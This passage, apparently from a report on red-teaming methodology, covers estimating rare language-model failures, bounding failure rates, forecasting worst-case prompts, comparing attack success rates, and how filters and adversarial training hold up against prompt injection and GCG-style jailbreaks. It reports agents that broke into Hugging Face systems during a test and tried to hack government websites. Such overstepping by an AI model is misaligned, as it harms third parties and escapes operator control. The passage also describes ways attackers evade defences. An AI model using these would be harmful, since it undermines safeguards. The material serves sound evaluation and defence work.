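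Even the best samplers estimated probabilities poorly. Fine-tuning at its largest budget was off by a factor of about four on average. Yet the real examples collected for that training, 1,221 on the median task, would be enough to estimate the probability to within about 3%. If a tester only wants to know how often one behaviour follows one prompt, and can do this many runs, ordinary sampling is simpler and more accurate.

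### Why a list of real failures gets the worst score

The benchmark includes a method called Replay, which stores the real examples collected for fine-tuning and returns one at random. Each one is a true posterior sample, but Replay's forward KL is 50, the worst possible score.

Forward KL compares exact texts, and replay gives zero probability to every response that isn't on its list. A 50-token response can vary in so many ways that none of the 250 held-out examples appeared on any of the lists, so each one added the maximum of 50. Fine-tuning on the same lists gave better scores in both directions on every task, so the fine-tuned models had learned something more general than the texts they had seen.

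The librarian's 1,000 spoilers would have the same problem. They match the failure posterior perfectly when sorted into four kinds, so their forward KL is zero. But if they were compared word for word with the next 250 spoilers, there might not be a single match, and the list would score 50. That score would be misleading, because the list is excellent evidence for a developer who wants to know what to repair.

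A high forward KL therefore doesn't prove that a sampler has missed a kind of failure. The sampler may only have given too little probability to the particular wordings that occurred. KL also adds up over the tokens of a response, so longer responses tend to have higher scores even if the sampler is equally good at each token. When Xun and colleagues tested two behaviours from WeirdChat with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, every method did worse than on the main benchmark, although neither behaviour was especially rare. One reason was the length of the responses. Another was that when the system prompt told the model to encourage self-harm, it did so too rarely to meet the 10% requirement in any run.

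### Sampling the prompts as well

The benchmark's main tasks vary only the responses to a fixed prompt. If that prompt asks for a plot summary, a perfect sampler would show every way the chatbot might give away the ending, in the right proportions, but it would never produce a role-play failure, because the user didn't ask for role-play. Xun and colleagues note that the same definition could also cover prompts if they were written by a language model that imitates users. Wu and Hilton did vary the prompts, but they drew each token independently, which isn't how real users write.

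Another option is to estimate the failure rate separately for many prompts and average them, but small changes in wording can make this unreliable. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the target model's refusals. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability was 1.3 in ten million with the original wording and 28% with another.

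Suppose one user in 100,000 chooses the second wording and everyone else chooses the first. The second wording accounts for about 96% of the harmful replies. A tester who samples 1,000 users' prompts has a 1% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, the tester will report a rate more than 20 times too low, even with a perfect estimate for every prompt in the sample.

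## What red-team results show about control of a model

Developers control a model to the extent that they can keep its outputs within intended limits on the inputs it will receive. The conclusions a tester can draw about control depend on both the result and how the tester chose the prompts. Red teams usually report one of four results.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
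| A found failure | The model can fail in this way, and its safeguards did not prevent it | How often it fails, and in how many other ways |
| A success rate | How often these attacks worked, with this judge and this number of attempts | How often other attacks would work, or how often ordinary users see failures |
| A repaired failure | The model now resists the prompts used to check the repair | Whether it resists different prompts |
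| A test that found nothing | An upper limit on the failure rate, if the tests were random draws from a known distribution | Failures on any other inputs |

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the library draws 3,000 messages at random from past conversations, runs each through its chatbot, and finds no spoilers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

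(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the chatbot failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. But a rate just under the limit would produce about 10,000 spoilers in ten million uses. The chatbot in the earlier examples fails once in 10,000 uses, so it would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time.

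Lower limits require many more tests. The library would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 uses, and 30 million to lower it to one in 10 million.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500, because the tests set a limit only on the rate of failures the judge can detect.

The tests must be independent too. Sampling 100 replies to each of 30 prompts also makes 3,000 tests, but if one prompt in 20 always causes a failure, a random set of 30 will contain no such prompts 21% of the time. The library could then miss a failure rate of 5%, which is 50 times the supposed limit.

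The limit applies only to messages like those in the sample. It no longer holds if a role-play prompt spreads on a forum, as in the earlier example.

### Why a failed search gives no such limit

An optimizer can try far more prompts than this, so it may seem more reassuring when it finds nothing. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts the budget of GCG's universal attack at 513,000 model evaluations. If a search of that size found nothing, the formula would give a limit of about 1 in 171,000.

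That number would be meaningless because the search's prompts aren't independent draws from the messages visitors send. The search also scores most of its prompts by their loss, without generating a reply that could pass or fail.

If a tester runs a search 300 times from independent random prompts and every run fails, the tester can be fairly confident that another run of the same search has less than a 1% chance of success. But a different search might succeed easily, as GCG did on Vicuna with strings that GBDA never produced. A tester who had only GBDA could have mistaken its failures for evidence that Vicuna was well controlled.

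Even a stronger attacker can overlook a weakness it could exploit. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Google DeepMind's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or an email. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, which fakes part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood it in only 36% of scenarios. The general attacker had apparently spent too many of its attempts on other techniques.

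ARCA checks only whether an optimizer finds a particular failure in a model. Its developers say they have not resolved how to certify that a model does not have that failure.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

A test with no failures shows only that each reply passed. One prompt may still have had a 1 in 100 chance of producing a failing reply, and another a 1 in a billion chance. Testers who measure these probabilities can learn something about failures they haven't seen yet.

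Erik Jones, who led the work on ARCA, later helped develop a method at Anthropic for predicting how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and bases the prediction on the highest of these probabilities.

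The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. The score rises with p. With a Gumbel shape, the share of prompts that score above a high value of ψ approximately follows

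ln(share above ψ) = a × ψ + b

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose one in 100 prompts in the library has a failure probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again.

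| Number of prompts | −ln p | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.19 | 11% |

If the library had taken one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts, it would probably have seen no spoilers. But the forecast suggests that ten million prompts will include one that produces a spoiler about one time in nine.

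For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 questions about how to make each one. They used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before assistant training, all now several generations old.

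The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This share rose to 86% when the method used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

Some misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. (The probabilities themselves were tiny, so the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02.)

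The probabilities were tiny partly because the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, which takes one run of the model per question. Like a target string, this measure misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question's probability of producing such a reply would exceed 50%.

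Small risks can also add up over many uses, even without a bad prompt. If a model is used 10,000 times and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 test questions.

Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with their reworded harmful requests. If F is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 prompts and applied it to the remaining 70%. This was an easier test because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. If no prompt in the sample used to estimate F exceeds the threshold, the estimate is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. Forecasts about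 prompts more likely to fail than any in that sample therefore still require extending a line beyond the data.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the distributions differ, and they point out that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Their largest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, so the library's jump from 1,000 prompts to ten million, which covers four, would go beyond what they checked. The ten highest scores may also all come from one kind of failure. If a rare wording triggers a different weakness and doesn't appear in the test set, the line's slope won't reflect it.

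An optimizer might find that wording, but it might also find prompts too rare to ever come up, or search among the wrong prompts and miss real risks. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest weighing the two kinds of evidence against each other, since they depend on different assumptions.

### When two success rates can be compared

A success rate above zero avoids the problem of drawing conclusions from an absence of failures, but it is still hard to use for ranking models because it also depends on the attack, the judge and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken many published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Both figures may be correct, but the difference between them doesn't show which drug is better.

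To compare attack success rates fairly, researchers need to specify what counts as a failure, which harmful goals attackers have, and what the attackers know and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. Two success rates are comparable if both accurately estimate the same quantity under such a specification.

The attack success rate depends on the number of attempts per request. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while model B always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 1% for both. With 100 attempts, it is 63% for model A and still 1% for model B. The average for one attempt is therefore not enough to predict the result of many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats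 the success probability of each request as unknown and models how it varies between requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2 chat models. At most decoding settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. Raising the temperature hardly changed that average until the temperature was very high, but it raised the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts. Some requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

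Researchers can also count an attack as successful if any attempt works, or only if every attempt works. If a role-play prompt produces a spoiler half the time, ten attempts will produce at least one spoiler 99.9% of the time and ten spoilers in a row 0.1% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures an attack's reliability by requiring every attempt to work, so the success rate falls as the number of attempts grows. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results for each, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. It also warns that, as attempts are added, the success rate changes differently for near-copies of one attack than for independent attempts.

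The requests used in red-team tests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates may mostly show that the models answered reasonable questions.

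Attackers may also have prepared differently. Damianakis and Psounis compared their untrained attacker with one that other researchers had trained on a related set of tasks. On the first attempt, the trained attacker succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios, and the fixed attack that the untrained one starts from succeeded in 10.4%. These rates are for attackers with different resources. Attempts also took different amounts of graphics-processor time, from about 0.6 seconds to about 14, so Damianakis and Psounis gave each attacker the same amount of computation instead of the same number of attempts.

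Even when the conditions match, a difference can rest on very few cases. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the paper's attacker succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, and two rivals succeeded in 5 each. A third rival could attempt only 57 of the scenarios, and it succeeded in 4 of them while the paper's attacker succeeded in 6. The paper describes this as a success rate 20% to 50% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 97 runs from about 3% to 13%.

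### A ranking that depends on the judge

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 harmful prompts to seven open-weight models and scored each reply in two ways. A simple rule counted any reply of at least 50 characters as a successful attack unless it contained a standard refusal phrase. A language model, Phi-4, also labeled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

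| Model | Phrase rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |

Attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Gemma 2 under the phrase rule, but Gemma 2 was more vulnerable under the other judge. Llama 3.1 went from the worst of the seven models to the second best with the change of judge, although its replies were the same.

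Much of the reversal comes from punctuation. The rule recognized refusals such as "I can't" only if they used a straight apostrophe, but Llama 3.1 often used a curly one. At least 49 of its 102 apparent successes were refusals the rule missed for this reason. Without them, its rate would fall to about 21%. That is still slightly above Gemma 2's, so the rest of the reversal must have other causes, such as how the second judge treats partial answers.

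The second judge may also be wrong. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and in a preliminary check, a person without expert training found much less harm than it did. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models tested. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the judge, but not which ranking is correct. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model, which would probably have exposed the apostrophe problem.

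### A repair that works on the attack it was built for

After finding a failure, developers often change the model or add a filter, then run the attack again to see whether its success rate falls. If it does, the repair has worked on that attack, but what they can conclude about how much it has improved control depends on which other attacks they try.

An early defence against GCG shows how misleading this can be. Because GCG's suffixes were mostly gibberish, a developer could block them by rejecting prompts with high perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The readable prompt in the earlier fluency example has a perplexity of about 5, and the gibberish one about 1,700.

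Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a set threshold. It caught every GCG suffix on four of five open-weight models and missed about 1% on the fifth. A second version, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time, caught every suffix on all five, but it also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions, which would be too many for most products.

The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request in that collection passes the filter. Developers who tested the filter only with GCG suffixes would measure almost perfect protection, even though it does nothing to stop harmful requests in ordinary English. None of the library's four kinds of spoiler involves gibberish, so the filter would barely change the failure rate there.

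Jain and colleagues also let the attacker adapt by adding a fluency term to GCG's objective. With enough weight on fluency, the suffixes almost always passed the first filter and passed the second filter 20% of the time, but they worked hardly better than no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker more. It raised the success rate before filtering from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the second filter from 17% to 32%. Filtering hindered the optimizers of 2023, but the prompt generators developed since then write fluent text from the start, so a filter would catch little of it.

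Even when the attacks are realistic, a narrow test can hide the vulnerabilities that a repair leaves in place. Damianakis and Psounis describe results from ASPIRE, a 2026 tool that attacks agents and counts distinct vulnerabilities as well as successful attacks. The three defences against prompt injection that it tested removed 18.8%, 12.5% and 7.3% of the distinct vulnerabilities. The second defence lowered the attack success rate most, even though the first removed more vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

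Some repairs make the judge less reliable, so success rates from before and after the repair are harder to compare. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of a defence that trains a model to produce meaningless text when it encounters unsafe content. Judges may make even more errors on such text than on ordinary replies, and this could account for part of any change in the measured success rate.

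### Whether training against known attacks helps with new ones

The basic fix is adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that make the model fail, train it to respond properly to them, and repeat. This might help the model resist attacks that nobody has tried if it learns what the prompts have in common, but it would do little if the model learns only to recognize those particular prompts.

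He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested this on Qwen3 4B, working as an agent on tasks such as banking and travel booking. They trained it on fixed attacks and on new ones from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The new attacks clustered around two templates. They then tested the trained model on families of attacks left out of training and against an attacker that searches for its weaknesses.

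| Version | Fixed attacks not used in training | Searching attacker | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| After training | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| After training with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

The middle two columns give attack success rates. Training against known attacks helped on average with unfamiliar ones, but for one family the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average alone would not show this increase, and someone who tested only that family might have concluded that the training was harmful.

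The model in the last row also learned to state, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. That request stays the same however an attacker words the injected instructions, which may explain why this version did better against unfamiliar attacks. The check that the training examples teach may matter as much as the number of attacks they include.

He and colleagues also tested whether training on more varied attacks produces better defenders. They rewarded the attacker for strategies that earlier attacks did not explain, trained a new defender on the attacks from each stage, and tested it on an unfamiliar family of attacks. With the reward, the success rate of those unfamiliar attacks fell from 50% at the first stage to 20% at the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends suggest that variety helps, but the final rates differ by only five percentage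 points, and the run with the reward started from a much higher rate.

Other results are mixed on whether training against some attacks protects a model from unfamiliar ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, one study found that models resist unfamiliar attacks better when their training covers more attack skills, even if the number of examples stays the same. Another found that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike those in the training set. The strongest evidence that narrow training generalizes comes from SecAlign, a 2025 defence trained on two simple kinds of prompt injection. Its developers reported that it also resisted stronger attacks of other kinds, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor. Narrow training can evidently protect against some unfamiliar attacks, but resisting a fixed set of them is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker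 who can keep trying.

Training can also move a weakness from one kind of input to another. Anthropic reported that after it trained a model to recognize instructions injected into tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat. A test that covered only tool results would have shown the improvement and missed the new weakness.

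He et al. measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on several published defences. On Qwen3 4B, the strongest fixed attack on each setup succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. These figures overstate the difference, because running adaptive attacks on all 420 test cases would have cost too much, so the researchers ran them on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Even if every attack on those 40 had failed, the success rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 7%, and the rate on other kinds of cases would remain unknown.

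*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls adversarial training the basic defence against jailbreaks but not a "silver bullet". It describes a variant that searches for harmful changes to the model's internal activations rather than to its prompts, so the training depends less on particular wording. It also warns that complete robustness may be out of reach, since the same problem in image classifiers has remained largely unsolved for a decade.

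### When a failure takes many steps

In 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other agents tried to hack government websites while doing ordinary data retrieval. Xun and colleagues cite both incidents as examples of rare behaviour that can do harm even if it happens only once. Each failure took a series of actions rather than a single bad reply to a prompt, so tests should cover the whole run, from the user's request to the agent's last action.

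Suppose the library turns its chatbot into an agent that can look up loans and send emails. A visitor asks it to send a friend some book recommendations. The agent looks up the visitor's past loans, which it is allowed to do, picks similar books, and emails the friend a list explaining that the visitor recently borrowed three books about bankruptcy. A judge that examined each action separately might approve them all, because looking up loans and sending email are both normal. It can detect the failure only if it has information about where the loan details came from and who received them.

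Counting steps as tests also makes an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the library runs 30 tasks of 100 steps each and sees no failures. If the steps were independent, 3,000 clean steps would limit the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 per step, which still allows a failure in up to 9.5% of runs. Counting 30 clean runs gives the same limit. Real steps aren't independent, because one bad decision can lead to others, so counting runs is safer.

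The tester also needs realistic surroundings. If x is the user's request, a₁, a₂ and so on are the agent's actions, and o₁, o₂ and so on are what it sees after each action, the probability of a run is

p(x) × P(a₁ | x) × P(o₁ | x, a₁) × P(a₂ | x, a₁, o₁) × …

When a model acts as an agent, it determines only the probabilities of its actions. Its observations come from websites, files, other people and sometimes attackers, and each one affects what the agent does next. A failure rate measured in a simulated library therefore applies to the real library only if the simulated web pages and emails resemble the real ones at every step. With a chatbot, the tester has to make that assumption only about users' messages.

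An agent can avoid every attack by doing nothing, so testers also need to check whether it still does its job. He and colleagues record how often the attacker's task succeeds, and how often the user's task succeeds with and without an attack. In their experiment, training without the reasoning step made the agent harder to hijack but worse at ordinary tasks. Developers who looked only at the attack success rate would have seen only an improvement.

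Agent tests often use a program to judge each run, for example by checking whether a forbidden payment went through. This avoids many of the errors that language models make when they judge text, but the program can detect only the outcomes its author thought of. If it checks only the final state of the accounts, it will miss a payment that the agent made and then reversed.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent tried to carry out the attacker's task but couldn't. To estimate how often this happens, Damianakis and Psounis gave the agent the attacker's task as if the user had asked for it, and counted the scenarios in which it succeeded at least once in 50 runs. If an agent can't complete a task even when its user asks for it, a failed attack is not evidence that the agent would resist. The same attacks could succeed far more often against a more capable model that is just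 as easy to mislead.
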